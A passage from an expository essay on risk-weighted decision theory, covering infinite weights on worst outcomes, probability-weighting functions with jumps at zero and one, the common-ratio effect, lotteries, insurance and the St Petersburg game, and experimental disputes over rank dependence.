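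He drops the requirement that decision weights add up to one. If they add up to some other finite number, we can rescale them and nothing changes. But w may also rise without limit as p approaches 1, as −ln(1 − p) does. Each outcome's weight is still the difference between two values of w, but the last difference, which is the worst outcome's weight, is now infinite. When two lotteries have different worst outcomes, the rule therefore prefers the one whose worst outcome is better, whatever else they contain. When the worst outcomes are the same, they cancel, and we compare what is left using the finite weights. Because w is strictly increasing, every improvement counts, so the rule respects dominance.

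Rules of this kind can still differ in their caution. One lottery gives an even chance of utility 2 or 0, and another gives equal chances of 2, x and 0. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them when x = 1. An agent with the weighting function −ln(1 − p) is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and one with tan(πp/2), another of Easwaran's functions, is indifferent when x is about 0.73.

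Easwaran contrasts his rule with classic maximin and with *leximin*, which compares worst outcomes, then the probabilities of those outcomes, then the next-worst outcomes, and so on until the options differ. Three options show how the rules differ. Option A gives a 90% chance of 1 and otherwise 0. Option B gives an 89% chance of 1,000 and otherwise 0. Option C gives 0.1 for sure.

| Rule | Ranking | Reason for ranking A and B this way |
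|---|---|---|
| Classic maximin | C first, A and B tie | Both have 0 as their worst outcome |
| Leximin | C, then A, then B | A has the smaller chance of 0 |
| Infinite weight, using −ln(1 − p) | C, then B, then A | Apart from the shared worst outcome, B is worth about 2,207 and A about 2.3 |

Easwaran suggests that classic maximin makes most sense for someone who has no idea of the probabilities and wants a single feature to compare. Leximin suits a single-minded concern with avoiding bad outcomes, because no gain higher in the ranking, however large, can make up for one more percentage point of risk at the bottom. Real-number weights can't reproduce leximin, because the weights near the bottom would have to be infinitely greater than those slightly higher up, and so on up the ranking.

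He also checks the rules against the seven axioms of Buchak's own theorem. Two of these prevent any event from having infinite weight, and he counts all three rules as breaking them. One of the two is small-event continuity, which requires that we can divide the possible states so finely that changing the outcome in any single piece, to any other outcome, leaves a strict preference intact. The example agent breaks this axiom too, because turning a sure 100 into 0 in even the smallest piece lowers the gamble's value below 90. An infinite weight on the worst outcome is compatible with the other five axioms. Leximin breaks two of those five, which make the size of utility differences matter, and classic maximin breaks the same two and another two connected with dominance.

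The count makes Easwaran's rule look slightly better than it is, because he first strengthens several of the axioms. As Buchak words them, classic maximin satisfies most of them vacuously. For example, one axiom concerns sequences of equally spaced outcomes, and maximin generates no such sequences to test. Still, Easwaran's stronger versions seem closer to the axioms' purpose.

An agent can also put infinite weight on both the best and worst outcomes, but then some options can't be compared. A coin flip between 100 and 0 has a higher best outcome than a sure 50 but a lower worst outcome, and neither infinite weight outweighs the other. The Hurwicz criterion and the example agent can compare such options because a and b are finite, and their ratio determines how the best and worst outcomes trade off.

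Easwaran presents his rule as the limit of ordinary risk aversion. For any one comparison between two lotteries, capping the infinite function at some large finite value gives the same answer, so one of Buchak's continuous functions would agree with it. But no single finite function agrees in every case, and the cases where they disagree are hard to accept. An agent with infinite weight on the worst outcome prefers C, the sure 0.1, to any lottery that might pay 0, even if the chance of that is one in a trillion and the lottery otherwise pays a million. The example agent also gives up some expected value for certainty, but it would choose this lottery.

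## Explaining choices between small chances

The way people choose between small chances is one reason to take a jump at zero seriously. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 66 students and university faculty the two problems below. The prizes were imaginary sums in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month.

| Problem | Chose 3,000 | Chose 6,000 |
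|---|---|---|
| 3,000 with probability 0.90, or 6,000 with probability 0.45 | 86% | 14% |
| 3,000 with probability 0.002, or 6,000 with probability 0.001 | 27% | 73% |

Within each problem the two options have the same expected value. Expected utility theory allows either choice in either problem, but it rules out taking the 3,000 in the first and the 6,000 in the second. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who takes the 3,000 in the first problem has 0.90 × u(3,000) > 0.45 × u(6,000), so 3,000 is worth more than half as much to them as 6,000. Someone who takes the 6,000 in the second has 0.001 × u(6,000) > 0.002 × u(3,000), so 3,000 is worth less than half as much. The second problem is the first with a 449 in 450 chance that the gamble is called off and pays nothing, and by the independence axiom that shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. But 86% took the 3,000 in the first problem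 and 73% took the 6,000 in the second, so at least 59% of the respondents must have done both.

This is called the common-ratio effect because the two chances shrink while their ratio stays the same. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, points out that it agrees with common sense. Certainty is very different from a coin toss, but hardly anyone cares about the difference between one chance in a million and two chances in a million.

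### The condition for a switch

Under rank-dependent utility, a lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth w(p) × u(x). Write r for u(3,000)/u(6,000). Preferring the 3,000 in the first problem requires w(0.90) × u(3,000) > w(0.45) × u(6,000), which means that r is above w(0.45)/w(0.90). Preferring the 6,000 in the second requires r to be below w(0.001)/w(0.002). So the chooser switches if

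w(0.45)/w(0.90) < r < w(0.001)/w(0.002).

Under expected utility, both ends of this range are 0.5, so no value of r lies between them. For the example agent, the lower end is 0.4325/0.815 = 0.531 and the upper end is 0.05085/0.0517 = 0.984. If its utility is x to the power 0.8, r is 0.574, and it switches to the 6,000 when the chance of winning it falls below about 17%. If its utility equals money, r is 0.5 and it takes the 6,000 in both problems, so this agent switches only if it also has some diminishing marginal utility.

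The jump at one plays almost no part in this switch. With only that jump (a = 0 and b = 0.10), w(p) is 0.9p below certainty, both ratios are 0.5 again, and the switch disappears. But a jump at one explains another pair of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, where one option is certain. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred 3,000 for sure to 4,000 with probability 0.80, but 65% preferred 4,000 with probability 0.20 to 3,000 with probability 0.25. This switch requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to lie between w(0.80) and w(0.20)/w(0.25). With a = 0 and b = 0.10 these are 0.72 and 0.80, so even someone whose utility equals money switches, because their ratio is 0.75.

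For losses, the two jumps exchange roles. Kahneman and Tversky also asked about the first pair of problems with every prize turned into a loss, and the majorities reversed: 92% preferred a 0.45 chance of losing 6,000 to a 0.90 chance of losing 3,000, while 70% preferred a 0.002 chance of losing 3,000 to a 0.001 chance of losing 6,000. The loss is now the worst outcome, and the example agent gives it a weight of 0.10 + 0.85p, so the two ratios become 0.558 and 0.992. The agent reproduces both majorities if, for instance, losing x has a utility of −x^0.8, so that each additional unit lost, like each additional unit gained, matters less than the one before.

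### Whether the switch needs a jump

Continuous weighting functions can produce the same switch. One example is Prelec's best-known function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. Another is w(p) = p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. The table gives w(p)/w(2p), which r must exceed for the chooser to take the smaller, likelier prize.

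| p | Example agent | Prelec, α = 0.65 | Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 0.984 | 0.792 | 0.663 |
| One in a million | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.655 |
| Limit as p falls to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.655 |

With r = 0.574, all three functions predict the popular choices in both problems. The switch therefore shows that w(p)/w(2p) rises as the chances shrink, but it doesn't show that w jumps.

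The limits in the last row have different causes. With a jump, w(p) and w(2p) both approach a, so their ratio approaches 1. Prelec's function falls to zero, but so slowly that halving an extremely small chance barely changes its weight. At one in a million, halving the chance still reduces the weight by about a sixth. Tversky and Kahneman's function behaves like p^0.61 near zero, so halving a small chance multiplies its weight by about 0.655, however small the chance is.

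Tversky and Kahneman's function also has trouble explaining these problems. Their median utility function is x to the power 0.88, which makes r 0.543. This is just below 0.555, so a chooser with the median estimates takes the 6,000 in the first problem, whereas 86% of people took the 3,000. As p falls, w(p)/w(2p) rises to a peak of about 0.715 near p = 0.11 and then declines. This is why Prelec notes that the function fails to give common-ratio violations at small probabilities. Someone with r = 0.69 would take the 3,000 when its chance was 0.90, switch to the 6,000 at 0.10 over the 3,000 at 0.20, and go back to the 3,000 when its chance was 0.002. Tversky and Kahneman describe the function as a good approximation between 0.05 and 0.95, and warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

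Prelec's axioms show how much depends on extrapolation. He imagines someone who is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. There are at least two natural guesses about how this pattern continues:

- *Compound invariance*: it survives when we square all the probabilities. If the person is indifferent between some sum for sure and a 1/4 chance of $30,000, they are also indifferent between a 1/4 chance of that sum and a 1/36 chance of $30,000.
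- *Conditional invariance*: it survives when we halve all the probabilities. If the person is indifferent between a 1/2 chance of some sum and a 1/4 chance of $30,000, they are also indifferent between a 1/4 chance of that sum and a 1/12 chance of $30,000.

If the first guess holds for any whole-number power, not just squares, it leads to Prelec's continuous function. If the second holds for any common factor, it leads to w(p) = exp(−(β/α)(1 − p^α)), which jumps from 0 to exp(−β/α) at p = 0. If this person gives a 1/2 chance a weight of 0.465, a function of each kind fits the two judgements exactly, and both functions give a 1/6 chance a weight of 0.216. But as p falls to zero, the first function falls to zero and the second falls only to 0.081. At one in a thousand, the weights are 0.017 and 0.086.

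Prelec proves that if shrinking both chances always favours the larger prize, conditional invariance cannot hold together with continuity at zero. An experimenter could therefore get some evidence about a jump by testing which of the two patterns people follow at ordinary probabilities. This evidence would still be indirect. A direct demonstration would have to show that the value of a chance of some fixed prize stays above a positive amount however small the chance becomes, and no experiment can show this because it has to stop at some smallest chance.

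### Lottery tickets and insurance

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although both usually cost more than they return on average. If the utility function curves the same way everywhere, expected utility theory can explain only one of these purchases. Diminishing marginal utility makes insurance attractive and lottery tickets unattractive, and increasing marginal utility does the opposite.

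The example agent buys both a lottery ticket and insurance, even with utility equal to money. It would pay 5.85 for a 1% chance of winning 100 and 10.85 to remove a 1% chance of losing 100, although the expected gain and the expected loss are each only 1. When two risks are independent, their best, worst and expected totals are the sums of the separate ones, so with utility equal to money the agent's valuations also add, and buying one contract does not make the other less attractive. If a ticket costs 5 and a policy costs 10, the agent values its position at −10.85 with neither, −10 with either one, and −9.15 with both. It therefore buys both, paying 15 for contracts that return 2 on average.

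A second ticket in the same draw would add only 0.85, because the first has already made winning possible. The agent therefore prefers to spread its tickets over separate draws. Ten tickets in ten independent draws, each with a 1% chance of 100, are together worth 58.5 to it. But 50 of that comes from the possibility of winning all ten, which has a probability of one in 10^20.

People behave in roughly this way when chances are small. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $400 at $12 and thought a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. Both figures exceed the average win or loss of $4, but the example agent's are much higher, at 23.4 and 43.4. When outcomes were likely, the students instead avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses. Like them, the agent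 would rather face a 95% chance of losing 100 than lose 95 for sure. But it treats an even chance of losing 100 as worse than a sure loss of 50, whereas the median student thought it only as bad as losing 42.

How much these results depend on utility equalling money varies with the weighting function. With Prelec's function and a utility of x^σ, a chance p of winning x is worth the same as a sure sum c when c^σ = w(p) × x^σ, so c/x = exp(−(1/σ)(−ln p)^α). The ticket is attractive at a fair price when c/x is greater than p, which happens when (−ln p)^(1 − α) is greater than 1/σ. Since −ln p grows without limit as p falls, every such person accepts a fair gamble at long enough odds, however quickly their utility flattens. With α = 0.65, the odds must be longer than about one in seven if σ = 0.8, and longer than about one in 1,400 if σ = 0.5. The same formula applies to losses and makes people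 insure against small enough risks. A jump at zero also makes people gamble at long enough odds, because the ticket keeps a fixed share of the prize's value even as the chance of winning approaches zero.

Responses to probabilistic insurance give some support to a jump, or at least a steep rise, in probability weighting at one. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine finding an insurance policy barely worth its premium, then offered them a *probabilistic* policy at half the premium. If damage occurs, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and gets full cover, and an even chance that the insurer refunds the payment and the customer bears the loss. An expected-utility maximiser with diminishing utility should prefer this policy to the ordinary one, but 80% of the students turned it down. The example agent would also turn it down. Faced with a 1% chance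 of losing 100, it values its position at −10.85 if it pays its maximum premium for full cover, and at −15.3 with the probabilistic policy. The second value is lower because the agent pays something and may still lose 100.

### A fortune at vanishing odds

The jump that makes the example agent buy a raffle ticket also makes it value any chance of winning 1,000,000 at 50,000 or more. It would pay 49,999 for a one-in-a-trillion chance. But it would pay almost nothing to improve those odds, because it values a one-in-a-million chance at only 0.85 more than a one-in-a-trillion chance. This is plainly wrong as a description of how people behave, and it looks even worse as advice.

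A milder version of this objection applies to continuous functions. Here is what each agent would pay for a chance of winning 1,000,000, with utility equal to money and the same parameters as before.

| Chance | Expected value | Example agent | Prelec | Tversky and Kahneman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 50,850 | 29,800 | 14,500 |
| One in a million | 1 | 50,001 | 4,040 | 219 |
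| One in a billion | 0.001 | 50,000 | 767 | 3.24 |

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) point out in *Probability Weighting Functions* that w(p)/p grows without limit as p falls to zero for both continuous functions. They think this conflicts with evidence that many people ignore very small chances. Still, the price of a chance at a given prize falls towards zero under these functions as p does, whereas under the example agent's function it never falls below 50,000.

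One reply is that utility doesn't equal money. If utility is x to the power 0.8, the agent's price for a vanishing chance of 1,000,000 falls to about 23,600, and if it is the square root of x, the price falls to 2,500, but a larger prize raises it again. A bounded utility function caps the price. With u(x) = x/(x + 10,000), for example, the price is about 521, and no prize can raise it above about 526. This limits what the agent can lose on a single ticket, but the agent still pays about 521 whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion. No utility function removes this indifference to the odds, which was part of the objection.

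A jump much smaller than 0.05 could also explain Kahneman and Tversky's two problems. With a = 0.0004, b = 0.10 and utility x to the power 0.8, the two ends of the range for r are 0.500 and 0.591, so an agent with r = 0.574 still switches. It values a vanishing chance of 1,000,000 at about 57, which is perhaps no more eccentric than some real purchases of lottery tickets. But these parameters no longer explain ordinary gambling, because the agent values a 1% chance of 400 at about 1.2, a tenth of the students' median. With a straight line between the jumps, the single number a has to account for the weights of both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance, and no value of a does both well. A smaller jump followed by a curve could do both, but the simple formula would no longer apply.

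Defenders of neo-additive weighting may answer that it was only ever an approximation for middling probabilities. On this view a is the point where a line fitted to the middle of the curve happens to meet the axis, and nobody should read a price for one chance in a trillion off it. This is reasonable, and much the same as the caution that Tversky and Kahneman attach to their own function. There is an advantage to a straight middle, too. Sadiraj, in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion*, considers an urn of 100 balls and someone who always prefers ten balls that pay $1,000 to five that pay $4,000 and five that pay nothing, however many of the other ninety pay $4,000 and however many pay nothing. If $4,000 has three times the utility of $1,000, a rank-dependent chooser with this preference must give an even chance a weight below 0.001, and so must prefer $20 for sure to an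 even chance of $20,000. The example agent avoids this absurdity because it follows expected utility in the middle and takes the $4,000 balls whenever both urns contain losing ones. (It thereby disagrees with most of the subjects in the experiments Sadiraj cites, who were indifferent or preferred the $1,000 balls.)

But a rule restricted to middling probabilities doesn't apply to chances of 0.001 and 0.002, so anyone who makes this reply can't also cite the second of Kahneman and Tversky's problems as evidence for the rule. They also give up the claim that possibility matters in itself, which distinguished a jump from a steep curve.

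### The St Petersburg game

The overvaluation of small chances becomes unlimited in the St Petersburg game. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. You win 2 if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each toss adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli's answer was that utility grows more slowly than money. An expected-utility maximiser with Tversky and Kahneman's median utility function, x to the power 0.88, would pay about 16.

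Probability weighting undoes this answer. In Buchak's form of the sum, the utility gained at each step up to a better prize is multiplied by w(p), where p is the chance of reaching that step. If utility is x^σ, each step is 2^σ times as large as the one before, and the chance of reaching it is half as large. The total is finite if the weights eventually shrink faster than the steps grow, meaning that w(p)/w(2p) settles below 2^(−σ) as p falls. For Tversky and Kahneman's function the ratio settles at 2^(−γ), so σ must be less than γ. Blavatskyy (2005) states this condition in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* and observes that the usual parameter values for cumulative prospect theory violate it. With σ = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each further toss eventually adds about 21% more than the previous one.

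Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, show that a lottery with a finite expected value can have infinite value under cumulative prospect theory. This happens with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates. For example, suppose the prize in the St. Petersburg game starts at 1.8 and grows by a factor of 1.8 with each toss, instead of doubling. The game then pays 9 on average, but someone with those parameters would pay any sum to play it. This never happens under expected utility with diminishing marginal utility.

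No bank could cover the largest prizes in these games, but even with a capped prize, some choosers would pay far more than the expected value. If the original game never pays more than 2^25, or about 33.6 million, its expected value is 26. A chooser with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates would pay about 990 for it, and the example agent would pay about 1.68 million.

With utility x^σ, the condition for a finite value depends on the same number r as the choice between 3,000 and 6,000, because the utility of any prize divided by the utility of one twice as large is 2^(−σ). The St Petersburg game has a finite value if w(p)/w(2p) settles below r as p shrinks. If the ratio settles above r, the game is worth an infinite amount to the chooser, who also takes a chance p of 6,000 over a chance 2p of 3,000 whenever p is small enough. This applies to anyone with a power utility function and either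 a jump at zero or Prelec's function, because in both cases the ratio tends to 1.

The available fixes therefore limit how far the common-ratio effect can extend. Making σ smaller than γ gives the St Petersburg game a finite value, but the model then no longer predicts gambling at long odds. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.61, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 is worth about 0.05, compared with an expected value of 1. Rieger and Wang (2004), in the working-paper version of their article, instead propose a weighting function that keeps the value finite whenever the expected value is finite. Any function with a finite slope at zero will do this if marginal utility is diminishing. In that case w(p) is never more than some constant K times p, so the rank-dependent total is never more than K times the expected utility. But if the slope at zero is also positive, w(p)/w(2p) returns to 0.5 as p approaches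 zero, and anyone with diminishing marginal utility must eventually switch back to the 3,000. The smallest chance in Kahneman and Tversky's problems is one in a thousand, so their results don't rule out a switch at smaller chances.

Neither cure works with a jump at zero. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function also fails, although it gives the game a finite value with either of the continuous weighting functions. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of the prize adds the same amount of utility. The example agent gives each of the infinitely many doublings a weight of at least 0.05, however unlikely it is to be reached, so the game's value is infinite. The same argument works for any utility function that grows without limit, so an agent with a jump at zero can put a finite value on the St Petersburg game only if its utility is bounded.

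## Experimental evidence on weighting near zero and one

Researchers have to infer a jump in w from choices at the probabilities they can use. The same choices can yield quite different weights, depending on how researchers estimate the weighting function from them.

### From valuations to weights

The most common method uses *certainty equivalents*. The subject states, or reveals through a list of choices, the sure sum she finds exactly as good as a lottery. Suppose she values a 10% chance of $100 at $15. If her utility equals the amount of money, w(0.10) is 0.15. If her utility is that amount to the power 0.8, w(0.10) is about 0.22. Because the estimate of w depends on the utility function, researchers usually collect many valuations, choose a formula for each function, and fit the parameters of both together.

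Fehr-Duda and Epper describe two Swiss data sets, one from students at two universities and one from a representative sample of German-speaking adults. In both, the median subject valued lotteries above their expected value when the better prize was unlikely, and below it when the better prize was fairly or very likely. This pattern is visible in the raw valuations, without any curve fitting. The fitted curves had an inverse-S shape in both samples, although individuals varied a lot and many had convex curves instead.

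A fit of this kind can get the size of the jumps wrong if every lottery has only one nonzero prize. Such a lottery is worth w(p) × u(x), and raising both factors to the same power changes none of the predicted choices. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker 2023) cites a 1988 paper on the certainty effect by Michèle Cohen and Jean-Yves Jaffray for this point. The power cannot create or remove a jump, but it can change its size. If the example agent has utility x to the power 0.8, it chooses among these lotteries exactly like an agent with utility x and jumps of 0.024 at zero and 0.123 at one. Lotteries with two different prizes above zero remove the ambiguity.

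Other methods avoid formulas. In Abdellaoui's (2000) method, the experimenter first finds a series of prizes equally spaced in utility for the subject, then uses them to find probabilities equally spaced in weight. Richard (2022) points out in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* that each question depends on earlier answers, so an early mistake affects all the later results. The method also yields only a handful of points, none at the very ends of the scale.

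### Measuring one step in probability against another

Abdellaoui's later work on axioms suggests a way to compare probability weights without knowing utilities. It uses one change in a lottery as a standard for measuring others. In the Allais choices, the standard is a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million. The popular answers show that raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% matters more than this standard, while raising it from 10% to 11% matters less.

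In 1996, George Wu and Richard Gonzalez used a related idea, giving subjects series of choices that differed only in an outcome common to both options and tracking how preferences shifted along each series. They concluded that w is concave up to a probability of about 0.40 and convex above it. They also found curvature well away from 0 and 1, which is evidence against a function that is straight everywhere except at its ends.

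An experimenter could in principle look for a jump at zero in the same way, by asking what increase from a 30% chance matters as much as an increase from zero to a very small chance. The table shows how the example agent and someone with Prelec's continuous function and α = 0.65 would answer.

| Step from zero | Matching increase from 30%, example agent | Matching increase from 30%, Prelec |
|---|---|---|
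| To 1% | 6.9 points | 10.3 points |
| To 0.01% | 5.9 points | 2.2 points |
| To one in a million | 5.9 points | 0.6 points |

The person whose probability weighting has no jump reacts more strongly to a 1% chance of winning than the person whose weighting has one. At one chance in 10,000, the person with the jump reacts more strongly, but a $1,000 prize at those odds is worth only ten cents on average. Experimenters struggle to pay subjects enough to make them think carefully about such small chances, and much of the evidence on them comes from hypothetical prizes.

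### Fitting a line with two jumps

Neo-additive weighting is easy to fit because three weights determine it. Wang's *Essays on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) proposes a method that needs no statistical fitting once these weights are known. The jump at zero is Tversky and Wakker's w(p) + w(q) − w(p + q). Adding 1 − w(p) − w(1 − p) to it gives the jump at one, b. For the example agent, w(0.2) = 0.22, w(0.4) = 0.39 and w(0.8) = 0.73. The jump at zero is therefore 0.22 + 0.22 − 0.39 = 0.05. The amount to add is 1 − 0.22 − 0.73 = 0.05, so b is 0.10.

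Wang compared a straight weighting function with jumps to curved functions. Subjects valued 16 lotteries, each paying £4, £8, £12 or £16 with a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They then made 96 choices between gambles with prizes of £6, £10 and £14 and probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. The curved functions fitted the data better, but the straight line with jumps did about as well at predicting choices outside the data used for fitting.

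This makes neo-additive weighting a reasonable approximation over the middle of the probability scale, but it is not evidence of a jump. If we apply Wang's formulas to someone with Prelec's continuous function and α = 0.65, we get jumps of 0.12 at zero and 0.18 at one, although that function has none. The formulas extend the line from 0.2 down to 0 and from 0.8 up to 1, where the experiment took no measurements.

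Two other results in Wang's thesis make it harder to treat a and b as stable traits. The first is that the weighting function Wang obtained from valuations was very different from the one obtained from choices, so a jump measured in one kind of task may not carry over to the other. Economists have long known that people may value one gamble more highly and yet choose another.

The second comes from an experiment with lotteries whose better prize had a probability of 0.09, 0.21 or 0.33. Subjects gave the better prize less weight when it was a larger multiple of the worse one, which no rank-dependent rule allows. The result also conflicts with the consistency in optimism that Webb and Zank's axioms require. However, it slightly eases the problem of people paying a fortune for a minuscule chance. If the weight of a small chance falls as the prize grows, the fact that people overpay for raffle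 tickets does not imply that they would pay 50,000 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1,000,000.

### Very unlikely events

In 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey auctioned insurance to laboratory subjects who stood to lose money. When the loss was unlikely, the bids fell into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others far more than the expected loss.

Average bids hide the difference between people who ignore a small risk and people who react to it very strongly. Suppose half of a group ignores a 1% chance of losing 100, and the other half, like the example agent, would pay 10.85 to remove it. The mean bid is then about 5.4, which implies a weight of 0.054 on the loss, although nobody in the group has that weight. A curve fitted to the averages would show moderate overweighting, even though half the group behaves as if w were flat near the end of the scale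 and the other half behaves as if w jumped there.

The results also depend on how people learn the odds. In most experiments on weighting, they read the probabilities. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev had one group read descriptions of gambles while another learned about the same gambles by pressing buttons and seeing sample outcomes. In one problem, people chose between 3 points for sure and 4 points with probability 0.8. Of those who read the description, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. Over several problems, people who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes had less weight than their probabilities.

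Part of the explanation is that subjects often never saw the rare outcome. The median subject drew about 15 samples in total from the two options. In seven draws from one option, an outcome with probability 0.1 fails to appear almost half the time. A jump in w wouldn't affect subjects who never saw the outcome, because it adds extra weight only to outcomes they know to be possible. The experiment therefore doesn't refute a jump among people who know the odds. But it limits what a jump can explain outside the laboratory, where people learn about many risks from experience.

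### Near certainty

The evidence for special treatment of certainty is more extensive. Fehr-Duda and Epper observe that most tests of the common-ratio effect include a sure option, so the evidence that people switch when they lose certainty is much stronger than the evidence that they switch when both options are risky from the start. They leave open whether the general effect holds across the whole probability scale. We would expect this imbalance if the weighting function jumped at one and were linear below it, but it is also partly a result of the questions researchers have chosen to ask.

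In a 2012 study, James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger had subjects divide money between an earlier and a later payment, each with a stated probability of arriving. Expected utility with discounting predicts that scaling down both probabilities by the same factor will not change the division. The prediction held well when all the payments were risky but failed sharply when some were certain. Andreoni and Sprenger took this as a sign of a direct preference for certainty. In an earlier working paper, they reported that expected utility performs well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects.

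Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda replied to the 2012 study in 2015, pointing out that two independent, uncertain payments together make one lottery with four possible outcomes. If subjects rank these four outcomes, ordinary rank-dependent weighting can produce the observed divisions. The dispute is therefore about how subjects understand the lottery, which the weighting function cannot settle. The 2012 results could still reflect either a jump at one or a continuous curve.

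### Does rank matter at all?

Everything so far assumes that people weight outcomes by rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this assumption in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* and concluded that it is false.

Their test uses lotteries with three prizes, such as $30 with probability 0.4, $24 with probability 0.3 and $18 with probability 0.3. They raise the $24 to $29 and measure how much they must take off the $18 to leave the subject indifferent. This amount, the *equalizing reduction*, depends on how much weight the subject gives the $24 compared with the $18. They then lower the $30 to $23 and measure the reduction again. Under expected utility, it should stay the same, because the $23 prize is common to both lotteries the subject compares. Under rank-dependent utility, it should change, because the $24 used to be the middle prize and is now the best.

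The equalizing reductions changed by −3% to +3%, and the confidence intervals ruled out changes in weight of more than 7%. Weighting functions fitted to certainty equivalents in the usual way predicted changes of 22% to 46%.

A straight weighting function would also produce no change. But when Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks the same, subjects responded as if w were clearly curved, with an average slope about 19% lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. They conclude that people distort probabilities but ignore rank. That would mean returning to a theory that weights each probability separately, with its violations of dominance.

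Bernheim and Sprenger also tested how splitting a prize affects a lottery's value. For example, a lottery might pay $30 with probability 0.6 and otherwise $20. The $30 prize can be split into two prizes, one just above $30 and one just below, each with probability 0.3. If subjects weight each probability separately and inflate the smaller ones, the split should abruptly raise the lottery's value. With rank-dependent weights, a tiny split should make almost no difference. In the experiment, such splits abruptly lowered the value. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with more outcomes because these are harder to understand, and that this dislike also explains the appeal of certainty, since a sure thing has only one outcome.

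### The replies

Some of the objections concern the experiment. Abdellaoui, Wakker and two colleagues circulated a critique in 2020 arguing that the subjects had used shortcuts instead of expressing preferences. The subjects may have crossed out the common prize without thinking, or lost interest over hundreds of similar choices about a few dollars.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions of the experiment online with 697 subjects in total. They displayed the lotteries visually, had subjects practice by drawing from each distribution 18 times, and multiplied the prizes by up to 16 (the largest were hypothetical). In six versions, subjects made only nine decisions. Some questions changed the common prize by $1 in one of the two lotteries to keep subjects from canceling it out. The follow-up also added a case in which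 the third prize is the worst of the three, which makes $18 the middle prize.

With this last addition, the experiment tests both jumps, even though its probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. The extra weights a and b don't depend on probability, so moving the third prize past the others should reveal them. The table compares the pooled results with predictions for agents whose utility equals money. Figures are in dollars, for a $5 increase in the $24 prize.

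| Third prize | Expected value | Example agent | Tversky and Kahneman's weights | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ($31) | 5.00 | 3.59 | 1.76 | 4.39 |
| Middle ($22) | 5.00 | 4.30 | 3.41 | 4.34 |
| Worst ($3) | 5.00 | 5.98 | 10.24 | 4.47 |

For the example agent, the reduction rises by 0.18 on a logarithmic scale from the first row to the second, and by another 0.33 from the second to the third. The observed changes were −0.01 and 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.03. In the questions that prevented crossing out, both changes were 0.01.

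Wakker was not persuaded. He argues that subjects care about differences between outcomes, so multiplying a prize of $24 by four does not motivate them if the increase is still $5. Only one version with real payments used a larger increase, of $20, and it paid just one subject in 20. He contrasts this with his 2007 study with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, which used differences of at least €20 and mostly found rank dependence. But that study also found weights that changed when the ranks did not, which no rank-dependent theory allows. It is also not a direct replication, because it concerned events without stated probabilities.

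The version with the $20 increase supports rank dependence less than Wakker hints. The reduction did change, but it was about 15% smaller (standard error 7%) when the $96 prize (the old $24 multiplied by four) was the best outcome than when it was in the middle. A jump at zero, like an ordinary inverse-S curve, predicts a larger reduction. Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh found a similar reversal in 1996 in lotteries of the same format. Wakker cites their result as a more serious problem for prospect theory than finding no change.

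Wakker also objects that the follow-up rests on failures to find an effect and reports no calculation of statistical power. The standard errors are small enough to largely resolve this objection, because the predicted changes for the example agent lie six and ten standard errors from the observed ones. His concern that subjects may have used a shortcut is harder to dismiss, because the two prizes in question had equal probabilities in every version of the follow-up. A subject who offset a gain of $5 with a loss of about $5 would have produced much the same averages. Subjects in the original experiment did respond when the probabilities changed, which suggests that they weren't relying entirely on such a shortcut.

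Wakker also criticizes the proposed replacement for rank dependence. Consider a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes, all barely above 1 and each with probability 0.01, and a 0.01 chance of nothing. If we weight each probability separately with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the lottery is worth a sure 6.9, more than six times its largest prize. A dislike of extra outcomes might lower this value, but Wakker argues that it cannot repair such violations of dominance. The evidence for this dislike is also mixed. By his count, three papers found that people mainly prefer fewer outcomes, nine found that they mainly prefer more, and five found the two preferences about equally.

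Bernheim and Sprenger therefore have stronger evidence against rank-dependent weights than for their own alternative. Wakker's position is roughly that a theory can fail a test and still be the best one available. He reported that Samuel Hirshman and George Wu were preparing a replication meant to correct the experimental problems. A replication with larger differences, real payments and unequal probabilities would tell us more than further argument about the existing data.

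### Noise

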